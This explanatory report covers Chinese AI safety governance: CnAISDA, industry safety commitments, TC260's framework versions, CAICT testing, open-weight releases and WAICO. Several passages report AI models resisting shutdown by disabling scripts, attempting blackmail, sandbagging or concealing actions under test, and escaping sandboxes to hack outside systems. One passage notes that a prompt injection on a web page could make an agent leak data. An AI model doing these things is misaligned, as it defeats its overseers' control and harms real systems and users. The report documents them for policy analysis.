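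### What it has done since

CnAISDA's largest event was a three-hour session at the World AI Conference in July 2025, the conference's first main session focused on AI safety. Shanghai's executive vice mayor opened it, and Huo called for international cooperation on frontier safety research and standards. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that people could use advanced AI to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. His warning matters more than most because CAICT tests models and advises a ministry.

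The 2026 event was smaller. On the evening of 18 July, CnAISDA held a closed-door meeting of more than 70 people at the same conference. They included delegates from Britain, the United States, India and Singapore, as well as science officials from foreign embassies, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). Yao presented his team's work on automated testing and listed misuse, loss of control and "cognitive erosion" as the main risks. The participants discussed whether countries could recognise each other's safety standards and what role AI safety institutions should play, but the organisers announced no agreement.

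CnAISDA says its job is to represent China in dealings with foreign AI safety institutions. Critics can reasonably conclude that it exists mostly for show, since its founders launched it in Paris and its website was only in English. Singer and colleagues themselves think Beijing supported it mainly to take part in global discussions, which a government with no intention of accepting limits could also want to do.

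Even so, a representative can be useful. Before 2025, a foreign institute that wanted to compare tests with China had to choose among rival Chinese organisations, unsure whether the government approved of any of them. It can now approach CnAISDA. The network's members have also worked with foreigners on practical matters. The Beijing Academy, for example, had collaborated with Singapore on red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make an AI system misbehave. Working with American institutions is harder, because Washington put the Beijing Academy on a trade blacklist in March 2025. The listing does not forbid non-commercial contact, but it probably discourages it.

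The lack of staff also matters less if the members do the work. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published a framework with red lines for several dangerous abilities, including self-copying and deception, and the lab tested 18 leading models against them. In February 2026, CAICT extended its safety tests to frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. But companies register for CAICT's assessments, according to ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. A developer that expects an embarrassing result can presumably choose not to register.

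Some of the association's experts have gained influence over Chinese standards, though not through the association. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, chairs the AI safety working group of TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, and Wei Kai of CAICT is one of his deputies. Both would probably be obvious candidates for those posts even if CnAISDA did not exist.

CnAISDA may also lose its role abroad. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that the new intergovernmental AI organisation in Shanghai would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. That had not clearly happened by July 2026, when CnAISDA still described itself as representing China.

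### What Chinese companies promised

The association has also put its name to a set of promises by Chinese AI companies. They predate it. On 24 December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, endorsed the AI Safety Commitments of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium that the industry ministry guides. They promised to:

- set up dedicated safety teams;
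- test their models, including by red-teaming;
- protect their data;
- secure their software and hardware;
- be more transparent and allow outside oversight;
- research the safety of frontier AI, especially AI agents and robots.

Most of this resembles the promises that mainly Western companies made at the Seoul summit that May. The main difference is that the companies in Seoul also agreed to define thresholds for dangerous abilities and to plan what they would do if a model crossed one. If a Chinese company found that its model could help someone make a biological weapon, its commitments would require it to manage the risk but not to withhold the model. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, suggests that Beijing may have considered red lines like those agreed in Seoul too restrictive when it wanted AI to boost the economy.

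At CnAISDA's session in July 2025, CAICT released a revised version. The companies now promised to prevent risks in "frontier fields", which the text did not define, and to take part in international discussions of AI safety. Five more companies joined, among them the phone makers Honor and Vivo. But Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) report in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that DeepSeek was missing from the second round. Concordia AI describes the five as joining the original 17, so the list may have kept companies that had not endorsed the new text.

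It is hard to tell whether the companies have kept their word. CAICT made a serious attempt to follow up by asking them to report on their safety teams and test data by March 2025. It then published short summaries of 43 common practices, but these were too general to show what any one company was doing.

Three Chinese companies, Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax, signed the Seoul promises. By October 2025 none had fulfilled them, according to AI Frontiers, although compliance was patchy elsewhere too. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found major gaps in risk disclosure and safety frameworks at Zhipu (by then called Z.ai), DeepSeek and Alibaba's cloud business, and similar gaps at two American companies, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. The next edition, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), rated Z.ai as more transparent than its Chinese peers.

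The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released since 2021, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. It found published safety results for only 31 of them, or 3.6%, and only nine had results available by launch. No major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public test results covering cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control.

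The 3.6% figure is a poor measure of broken promises, because the count begins more than three years before the companies made any. The count also leaves out private tests, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. The lack of public tests for the most dangerous abilities is stronger evidence of broken promises. The companies had promised both testing and transparency, and by September 2026 they had had well over a year to publish such tests.

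The commitments may yet become rules, as the same alliance's pledges have before. Singer reports that the alliance's recommendations in 2019 and 2020 laid the groundwork for China's regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The ministry remains close to the alliance, and a ministry deputy director-general attended the plenary in February 2026, according to SESEC's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026*. But the earlier rules dealt with content and consumers, which regulators already cared about. SemiAnalysis found that by autumn 2026, China's binding rules still did not require companies to assess a frontier model's risks according to its capabilities.

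### Did the group influence Xi?

On 25 April 2025, ten weeks after the Paris launch, the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. Xi warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of "technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response", in China Daily's wording (*Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI*, 2025). Singer and colleagues suggest that the people behind CnAISDA may be influencing the leadership's thinking. According to a ChinaTalk analysis, Xi's language was also in some ways closer to the association's Paris document than to earlier policy texts.

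The resemblance is limited. The founders asked in Paris for early warning and for the world to keep track of the most advanced AI systems, but the published text does not mention emergency response. The official account of Xi's remarks does not mention red lines or threats to human survival. Those are the group's most distinctive ideas, so including them would have been much better evidence of its influence. Xue, Yao and Fu had signed the Venice statement, which covered both early warning and emergencies, so they could still have passed those ideas on by another route.

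Emergency planners are at least as likely a source. On 25 February the government published a new national emergency plan that listed AI among the risks to monitor, alongside animal epidemics and financial disturbances. Three days later, a Politburo session on public security grouped AI with natural disasters and food safety, and called for prevention. The plan replaced one from 2005, and officials had almost certainly been drafting it long before the Paris launch.

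Xi's wording on AI may also have been stock language. Xinhua reported that at a later Politburo session on natural disasters, he told officials to strengthen "monitoring and early warning" and improve emergency plans. This suggests that Chinese leaders talk about many kinds of hazards in this way.

Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo that day and, according to the translation by CSET (2025), made suggestions for its work. Singer and colleagues do not name him among the founders of CnAISDA. His suggestions are not public, but he had a more direct chance to influence the session than anyone known to have worked on the association.

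Xue and his colleagues had been warning officials for years, and they may have helped persuade the government to treat AI as a public hazard. But there is little evidence that CnAISDA itself changed what Xi said in April.

In their June study, Singer and his co-authors proposed judging the association's influence at home by whether top leaders took frontier safety seriously at the Shanghai conference in July and whether concrete commitments followed. Premier Li Qiang largely repeated his message from the year before, and the companies made only small changes to their promises. By October, Elmgren and colleagues had concluded that CnAISDA had so far taken "little substantive action" on risks that could affect the whole world.

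## China's own AI safety standards, from paper to practice

CnAISDA has mostly held meetings, but other Chinese institutions have been writing safety guidance for companies. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, has published a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The framework now describes nearly the same dangers as the scientists who proposed the red lines. But companies do not have to follow it, and the mandatory rules put political content first. China therefore does at home only part of what its experts recommend abroad, although new rules on AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, have begun to narrow the gap.

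### Three versions in three years

TC260 released version 1.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024. Its stated aims were to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and promote consensus among governments, companies and researchers, according to the committee's own English translation, reproduced in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024). The framework set out principles, a list of risks, technical remedies and safety guidelines. Version 2.0 kept that structure a year later, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, found "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks" even in the first version.

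Version 2.0 covered nearly thirty risks. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) singles out the drafters' additions on jobs, open-weight models and catastrophes. The drafters warned that extremists might use AI to learn about nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. They advised developers to keep sensitive data on those subjects out of training, and to build in "circuit breakers" and one-click controls for stopping a system in an extreme situation. They also warned that criminals could train malicious versions of open-weight models more easily, but recommended little beyond better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to the next, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying.

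TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, released on 14 September 2026, goes further. Its preface says that AI has begun to improve itself in a way that speeds up its own progress, and that people should watch whether this outruns their ability to predict and control it. Its list of risks from models includes systems that acquire permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities or refuse users' instructions.

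A box in the text gives examples, which the drafters credit to industry reports without naming the models. Some models kept working after a user told them to shut down, by changing or disabling the shutdown script. Others recognised that they were being tested and, to get a more favourable result, deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. Models trying to raise their test scores also broke out of their isolated environment and hacked into real systems outside it. The drafters conclude that such behaviour makes safety tests less reliable.

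| Version | What the drafters emphasised | What they asked of developers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | Flaws in the technology and risks in its use | General technical measures and safety guidelines |
| 2.0, September 2025 | Open-weight models, jobs, weapons knowledge, loss of control | Keep weapons data out of training; build in ways to stop a system |
| 3.0, September 2026 | Agents, robots, self-improvement, deception, escape from tests | Limit what agents can do; require human approval for risky actions |

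The most practical advice in version 3.0 is an appendix on agents. OhmyNews, a South Korean news site, compares its approach to how a company manages staff. Each agent gets its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and a human must approve high-risk actions. When a company retires an agent, it should cancel the agent's credentials and remove any processes still running. For example, an accounting agent might be able to read invoices but need a manager's approval to pay one. Once the agent was retired, nobody could use its old password to make payments.

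TC260's lists now include a counterpart to each of the scientists' five red lines, which cover self-improvement, unauthorised power, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and deception. But the scientists wanted to forbid these things, while TC260 treats them as risks to manage. Version 3.0 calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority", and for catastrophic risks, it promises to study guidelines that countries could agree on.

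The two groups also judge danger differently. TC260 grades a system's risk by where people use it, how intelligent it is and how many people it reaches. The scientists' first red line depends on what a model can do, so a model that can copy itself onto other computers would cross it even if only ten researchers used it in one university laboratory. Under TC260's approach, the small number of users and the controlled setting would presumably count towards a lower risk grade.

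Grading by use makes sense for many products, since a mistake in a hospital matters more than one in a game, but it works badly for a powerful open-weight model. Whoever downloads the model decides how to use it, so the developer cannot know the setting or the number of users in advance. A sensible grade would have to depend mostly on what the model can do.

### Who writes the framework

The CAC guides the project. For version 3.0, TC260 brought in the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, the CAC's own data and technology centre, research institutes and companies, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). OhmyNews counts 26 organisations. Version 2.0 acknowledged Alibaba and Huawei, so companies regulated by the CAC help write its advice to them.

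Some of the experts who talk to foreigners also have roles in this system. One is Zhou Bowen, who chairs TC260's AI safety working group. His deputies include officials from the national cybersecurity emergency team and a research institute of the public security ministry. Concordia AI reports that at the group's first meeting, in March 2026, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks and exploring how countries could recognise each other's test results. Chinese experts say similar things at international conferences, but here Zhou was addressing the people who draft China's standards.

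Foreign research enters the same way. This is easiest to see in *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书* (2026), a January report by CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, because it has footnotes. The report cites an experiment by Palisade Research, an American group, in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted being shut down in 7 of 100 tests despite an instruction to allow it. It also cites a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail 84% of the time to avoid being shut down.

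The CAICT report also recommends foreign methods for catching such behaviour. Testers can mislead a model about whether it is in a test, disguise a test as an ordinary task, or monitor the reasoning it writes out before answering. The report mentions the scientists' Venice and Shanghai statements as well, including the call for red lines. According to ChinAI, the report's four authors have affiliations that include the industry and public security ministries, so people inside government had evidently seen this research.

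Eight months later, TC260 described the same resistance to shutdown, so an American experiment became part of the official Chinese account of AI risks. TC260 may have learned of Palisade's work from CAICT or read it directly.

### What companies actually have to do

Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said on state television that version 3.0 is guidance and not a compulsory law, but that regulators can use it as a ruler to measure companies (杭州网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). A company that ignores the guidance therefore takes some risk, even though it breaks no rule.

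Binding rules require a company to assess a generative AI service's safety and file the service with the CAC before offering it to the Chinese public. The standard behind these checks took effect on 1 November 2025. Earlier that year, the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, reported that the standard would require developers to filter their training data, follow rules for labelling it, and test the finished model with a bank of at least 2,000 questions. Developers must update the bank at least monthly and cover every language and type of content the service offers.

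The standard lists 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. These include undermining national unity, endangering national security, and promoting terrorism and extremism. Those phrases could describe real dangers, so the China Media Project looked at sample questions partly created by an organisation that helped draft the standard. The samples treated advocating human rights as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as possible extremism.

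The project's Alex Colville then asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek recommended none and praised the government's cultural policy. Alibaba's Qwen named some programmes but also promoted official ones. The test was small, but a developer following the sample questions would want these answers.

Colville argues that foreigners who think China's views on AI safety are converging with theirs have misread what Chinese companies mean by "safety". Ten of the 17 companies that signed the AI safety commitments in December 2024 also contributed to this standard. When they promised to red-team their models, they may well have meant testing them with the question bank.

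A question bank also can't directly test for many frontier risks, because they depend on what a model can do rather than what it says. A model could answer all 2,000 questions acceptably and still escape from a test environment when run as an agent. To find out whether it will, an evaluator has to put it in one and give it tools.

### Is concern about frontier risks becoming binding?

Sheehan and Singer's study of version 2.0 is a good answer to the China Media Project, though they do not mention it. They agree that control of political content has driven China's binding AI rules and probably will continue to do so. But they argue that Chinese policymakers have also become more worried about open-weight models, weapons and loss of control, and that the framework is an early guide to future rules.

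The timetable partly supports them. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a plan for the technical standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after version 2.0, it invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading risks. It also launched version 2.0 during China's Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event, though it could have waited a week for the UN General Assembly. Sheehan and Singer conclude that the main audience was Chinese officials and developers, which makes the document more credible than a message meant only for foreigners. Version 3.0 also came out at Cybersecurity Week, though the foreign ministry cited it to foreign reporters the next day.

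However, the early standards that Sheehan and Singer describe as already in force were about labelling AI-generated content. Labels help people recognise fakes, but they don't stop a model from escaping or helping to build a weapon. Up to that point, the record was consistent with Colville's view that content comes first.

The rules on agents are better evidence for Sheehan and Singer's argument. In May 2026 the CAC, the planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Developers must improve their ability to detect, interrupt and block an agent's improper actions and to recover afterwards. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, the chief executive of Concordia AI, said it would be the first in the world.

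A popular product, the AI agent OpenClaw, probably did more than the red lines to bring this about. It spread rapidly in China in early 2026, and cybersecurity officials warned that hidden instructions on a web page could make it leak data. The state security ministry's "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" for OpenClaw users warned that the agent could also spread misinformation. Concordia AI believes the episode will speed up agent standards that were already in preparation. Regulators moved quickly when ordinary people in China could see the problem, as they did with the delivery riders in 2020.

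Chinese legislation has moved more slowly. A 2025 revision of cyber legislation mentioned AI but created no new duties for AI developers, according to AI Safety in China. Legal scholars at CASS have proposed requiring developers to monitor for and prevent catastrophic loss of control, but it is unclear whether or when China will pass a general AI law.

Officials admit that testing is behind as well. Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data centre said that China urgently needs routine professional tests to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' safeguards. In the same article, 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system that combines companies' own assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. The Venice signatories also wanted someone other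 than the developer to check safety claims, but Li was describing Chinese checks on Chinese companies, which foreigners would have to take on trust.

### CAICT's lower priority for loss of control

Some of the government's own technical advisers thought loss of control was not urgent. In November 2025, CAICT rated the risk of losing control over artificial general intelligence as medium-to-low, considering the technology's immaturity as well as the severity and likelihood of the harm. It rated data leaks from chatbots higher, at medium, because they were much more likely, though less severe.

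This method can undervalue rare disasters. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that kills a million people has the same expected death toll as an accident certain to kill a thousand, but society could recover much more easily from the second. Still, CAICT had a reasonable case for starting with dangers its testers could already measure, and its own tests had found one such danger.

Concordia AI summarises CAICT's tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu):

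- Two models were high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable".
- Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts.
- In 9.5% of cases the code could do real harm without any changes.
- The models refused fewer than 40% of requests that used advanced techniques to get around their safeguards.

Evidence at the time also suggested that autonomous attacks were some way off. Chinese researchers, including some at Shanghai AI Lab, tested seven frontier models on realistic hacking tasks, and none got past real cyber defences. But by September 2026, TC260 was describing models that had escaped from tests and attacked outside systems. Those incidents fall well short of the risk CAICT had ranked, losing control of a far more general intelligence, but they make a low estimate of its likelihood harder to defend.

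CAICT's later work gives the subject more attention. Its January 2026 report omits the priority ranking and describes deception and resistance to shutdown as behaviour of current models. The report still places AI that surpasses people or becomes self-aware in the distant future. In February, CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark. This amounts to a partial revision of the old ranking, which CAICT has not publicly replaced.

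It is less clear how much of this CAICT will test. Its first benchmark, in April 2024, covered models' desire for power and hostility to humanity, but the results it published in early 2025 covered only hallucination, or false statements that a model presents as fact. The first results of 2026 covered agents on personal devices, and the test categories announced for the first half of the year included only part of the new list. CAICT has also usually withheld the models' names, so customers cannot use the results to avoid the worst ones.

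### Open models and new restrictions in 2026

China's approach to releasing models came under pressure in the summer of 2026. On 16 July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which it called the largest open-weight system yet. Independent evaluators ranked it third among all model families on several broad benchmarks, according to AKE's consultancy briefing *China* (2026). In August, researchers said K3 had bypassed a test sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute. A sandbox is a sealed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems.

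K3 was not unusual in this, since OpenAI agents had also escaped in July and broken into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. But Moonshot, unlike OpenAI, cannot fix every copy of its model. TC260 acknowledges this drawback of openness in version 3.0, but also criticises closed models because outsiders find them hard to audit. Hugging Face's investigation of the July break-in is a good example for defenders of openness, because it used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, after more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful.

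Chinese companies then became somewhat more cautious. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, and Moonshot restricted Kimi's use for cyberattacks, according to AI Safety in China. ByteDance set up a new safety department. A staged release can be valuable for an open model because the developer may find a dangerous flaw while it can still withdraw the model. These steps took the companies some time or lost them some customers, but they are weak evidence of what Chinese diplomats would accept, unless officials asked for the steps.

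Meanwhile, the government was considering its own limits. From June 2026 the Ministry of Commerce led closed-door talks with companies including Alibaba and ByteDance about foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The options ranged from simple registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. By 29 October China had new AI export controls, though AI Safety in China judged that they would not end open-weight releases. Beijing may manage such models in tiers, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*.

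China would lose real benefits by restricting releases. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* points out that free models win goodwill abroad, bring customers to Chinese cloud services and help start-ups attract investors. Foreigners can also run these models on their own chips, which helps developers that are short of chips. An analyst on Sinica Podcast's *Trivium China Podcast* said the government is trying to balance the competitiveness of its models against cybersecurity and control.

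But an export control is a costly signal about safety only if safety is the reason for it. Beijing could equally want to keep valuable technology away from competitors, as Washington does with chips. One test is whether the limits also apply inside China. A model that can help foreign criminals attack a power grid can also help Chinese criminals, so a government worried mainly about misuse would restrict access for both. If only foreigners lose access, competition is the more likely motive.

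Concordia AI's measurements suggest that AI risks are growing faster than safeguards. In its report on the first quarter of 2026, it found that frontier models were getting better at refusing misuse but were no longer getting safer against loss of control. In August, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. These trends do not show that Chinese models are more dangerous than American ones.

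### Which standards could match

Chinese and foreign standards would be easiest to match on how AI agents behave. Chinese institutions already cite the same experiments as Western laboratories, and a test of whether a model escapes, copies itself or disables a shutdown script does not depend on politics. Permissions for agents and categories for reporting accidents are also good candidates, and TC260 published guidelines for the latter in September 2025. CAICT also refers to the international standard for managing AI systems and the American government's voluntary risk framework, so the two sides share some vocabulary.

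Matching would fail most clearly on political content. CAICT found that Chinese and foreign evaluators use similar methods, but the Chinese focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. A foreign regulator could not accept a single Chinese safety score that rewarded a model for refusing to discuss Uyghur culture. It might accept a separate result for cyberattacks, if the Chinese testers published one.

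TC260 has also written China's complaints about American policy into its technical guidance. Version 3.0 lists other countries' export controls as a safety risk because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. OhmyNews notes that an appendix on trustworthy AI includes respect for national sovereignty and the right not to be forced to choose sides. Even if every test in the document were sound, an American negotiator could hardly endorse all of it without criticising American law.

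Loss of control seems to be common ground, but Chinese and American experts have not agreed on what it means. Chinese scholars wrote in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) that the Chinese literature had no established definition of the term as applied to AI. The ordinary word, *shikong*, can mean either that people can no longer manage a system or that the system has stopped following its rules or their wishes. If an agent sends one forbidden email and an engineer stops it immediately, that is loss of control only in the second sense. The American experts' glossary uses only the first sense. A shared limit on loss of control would need to specify which failures count, because a chatbot that broke a censorship rule might count under the broader Chinese meaning.

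## Xi Jinping's 2026 speech and the new Shanghai organization

Xi Jinping himself used the word *shikong* (loss of control) in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, his keynote speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. He said countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" because AI is advancing so quickly. A statement from Xi carries the highest authority in China, but he named no limit that China would accept. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which his government had launched the day before, exists mainly to spread AI to developing countries.

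### The official position before the speech

China's basic text on the subject is the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023. He warned of risks that are hard to foresee and asked countries to give equal weight to development and *anquan* (safety or security). He also said every country has an equal right to develop AI, whatever its political system, and supported UN discussions about an international institution to govern AI. China sent the Initiative to a UN commission on science and technology two years later (China, 2025), so officials evidently still considered it current.

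Soon after Xi announced the Initiative, China signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain, although Britain had organised it outside the UN. Ding Xuexiang's main addition at Davos in January 2025 was a warning about reckless competition between countries.

The government's fullest list of proposals was the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025, which Geopolitechs (2025) reproduces in English. Only one of its 13 points is mainly about safety. That point proposes that countries assess risks promptly, improve research on making AI systems understandable, and "explore" managing AI in tiers according to risk. For technical standards, the plan favours existing bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, where China already has a seat.

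The drafters also propose that countries recognise each other's platforms for safety testing, which would let a developer test a model once and have the result count abroad. But they list this idea as a form of help for developing countries, alongside joint laboratories and training, so they may have been thinking more of poorer countries relying on Chinese test centres than of China and the United States accepting each other's results.

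### What Xi asked for

Safety was the second of Xi's four main points in Shanghai, after openness and innovation. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and said that AI must remain "always under human control".

Monitoring, warnings and emergency response could be parts of a serious system. If an AI agent escaped from a laboratory, monitoring would detect it, a warning would alert the people at risk, and an emergency team would shut it down. But Xi did not say who would do the monitoring, or whether one government would have to warn another. If a Chinese model copied itself onto computers in Brazil, Beijing would have to tell the Brazilian government under an international warning system, but not under a purely Chinese one.

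The official English translation also makes Xi sound slightly more cautious than he was. Where the translation has China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", Xi said in Chinese that China always gives equal weight to development and *anquan*, the same balance as in 2023.

Chinese officials were more specific in the conference's closing document, which Jiemian published in full as *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). Four of its 15 points are mainly about risk. They cover threats to power grids and banks, and the need for clear limits on what AI agents may decide. One says that "global leading AI enterprises should advance R&D with prudence" and equip their models with guardrails.

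That request applies to Chinese companies too, so the foreign ministry's reaction to Dario Amodei two months later looks less like a rejection of caution itself. The commitment is still weak, because a chair's statement is the host's account of a meeting, and officials did not define "prudence" or offer to enforce it on China's own developers.

### What WAICO is for

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organization in July 2025, and Xi promoted it that November at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement, including China, Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia and Kazakhstan. Wang Yi signed for China, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026).

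Eight more countries signed at the end of the month, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November the total was 38. *Waico*, an October opinion piece in The Business Times, notes that no member of the G7 or the European Union had joined the original 29.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, has examined the agreement article by article. Addressing AI's risks together is one of the organization's four purposes. The other three are about making AI available to all, expanding cooperation and narrowing the gap in access between countries. WAICO may deal only with civilian AI, so it cannot take up autonomous weapons or build on the nuclear statement of 2024. It has six functions:

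- match members that need AI with members that can supply it;
- help countries build up their own AI capacity;
- align members' development strategies, governance rules and technical standards;
- encourage joint research and open-source AI;
- promote global governance that converges with the UN's work;
- cooperate with other international organisations.

Safety standards could come under the third function, but members are not required to write any. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of former Soviet states, lists harmonising technical standards first among WAICO's main functions. Many such standards have little to do with safety. For example, a rule on how a Kazakh company's AI agent identifies itself to a Chinese payment service would help trade, whereas a safety standard might test whether the agent obeys an order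 to stop.

Magliveras thinks WAICO could eventually adopt binding principles without a new treaty. He does not mention any power to inspect members or test their models. A WAICO limit on frontier AI would fall almost entirely on China, which appears to be the only signatory with companies at the frontier. If Beijing accepted a limit that did not bind American companies, that would be strong evidence of its commitment, but the disadvantage to Chinese companies makes this unlikely.

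The voting rules are a small concession by China because they allow it to be outvoted, whereas it can veto substantive resolutions in the UN Security Council. Members decide by consensus if they can, and otherwise by two-thirds of those present and voting, with a quorum of two-thirds of all members. If all 38 signatories joined, 26 would make a quorum, and if only those 26 voted, 18 could carry a decision. But China is the host and chief sponsor, and any member can leave with a year's notice.

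WAICO may affect how countries use AI more than what developers build. The Business Times argues that it could shape AI use worldwide without formal authority. If members agreed on a common test for AI in hospitals, and Chinese suppliers already passed it, those suppliers would have an advantage even if the test were voluntary. WAICO can also accept money from companies if its Council approves, so AI developers could help fund a body that coordinates standards for their products. The agreement forbids contributions that would distort WAICO's purposes.

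Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, AI centres with six regional groups, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. These promises are good evidence that China wants to share its AI abroad, which also brings it customers and friends. But they do not restrict what China may develop.

China has also moved quickly on ratification. Xinhua reported that China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, and La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* reports that the foreign ministry said China was the first to ratify. The agreement needs only three ratifications to take effect. Klerk.ru, a Russian business site, says it took effect on 26 November, but gives the same date for the Russian decree accepting it and may have confused the two.

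### Beijing's conditions for a global rule

Chinese officials have set much the same conditions for worldwide AI rules since 2023:

- The UN should be at the centre of the process.
- Developing countries should have an equal voice.
- The rules should respect different political systems and cultures.
- Countries should not use national security as a reason to restrict technology.

Beijing seems to treat the first two as preferences more than requirements. It signed the Bletchley Declaration outside the UN, made its nuclear promise in a meeting between Xi and the US president, and agreed in 2026 to hold AI talks with Washington alone. So when officials insist on a UN process, they probably mean it for global rules and are leaving themselves free to make a deal with the United States.

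China has consistently supported the UN's AI bodies. In the Action Plan, it backed a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a month before the General Assembly set up both in Resolution 79/325. The Assembly approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026 over strong American objections, according to LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The Dialogue first met that July, and China endorsed both bodies again in the chair's statement the same month.

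Here China is clearly more willing to take part than the United States, but its support commits it to little. Magliveras argues that neither body can produce binding rules, and says that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI. A government could support both bodies just as strongly whether it wanted to avoid limits or hoped the bodies would lead to something stronger.

Founding a separate organization in Shanghai is also somewhat at odds with calling the UN central. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, did not seem to object. He attended the conference and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

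The condition about political systems would be a much bigger obstacle to shared rules on what chatbots may say than to a ban on AI that copies itself. Beijing may also apply the principle selectively. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, points out that Taiwan is building its own language model, partly to depend less on Chinese data, and doubts that Beijing would welcome this as cultural diversity.

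Xi's objection to security restrictions is the part of his speech that is hardest to reconcile with enforceable red lines. He wants countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. He meant mainly American controls on chips. But if a country refused to ban self-copying AI, other governments might want to stop selling it advanced chips. The scientists in the IDAIS meetings had proposed cutting such countries off from global markets. Xi did not say how to distinguish a legitimate safety measure from an attempt to hold a rival back.

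China will need such a distinction too, because by the end of October it had introduced its own export controls on AI, which other countries could describe in Xi's terms. Xi did not, however, make cooperation on safety depend on Washington lifting its controls. He raised that complaint right after calling for human control of AI, as a second recommendation to countries.

### Fear of AI or a bid for leadership?

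Specialists disagree about why Xi spoke as he did. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of short responses to the conference, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says the speech was his first known mention of loss of control specifically in relation to AI. He had raised the danger in January, but at a Politburo session on future technologies in general. Arcesati thinks the term probably refers to AI systems that misbehave, and that his phrase "inherent and secondary risks" may indicate worry about flaws in the models themselves.

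But Arcesati doubts that China's leaders fear the same things as foreign safety researchers. An essay in the Party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, suggests a broader idea of human control that includes preserving people's judgment and power. A judge who copied an AI's verdicts without reading them would lose control in that sense, even if the AI followed every instruction. Western researchers worry more about a superintelligence that people cannot stop.

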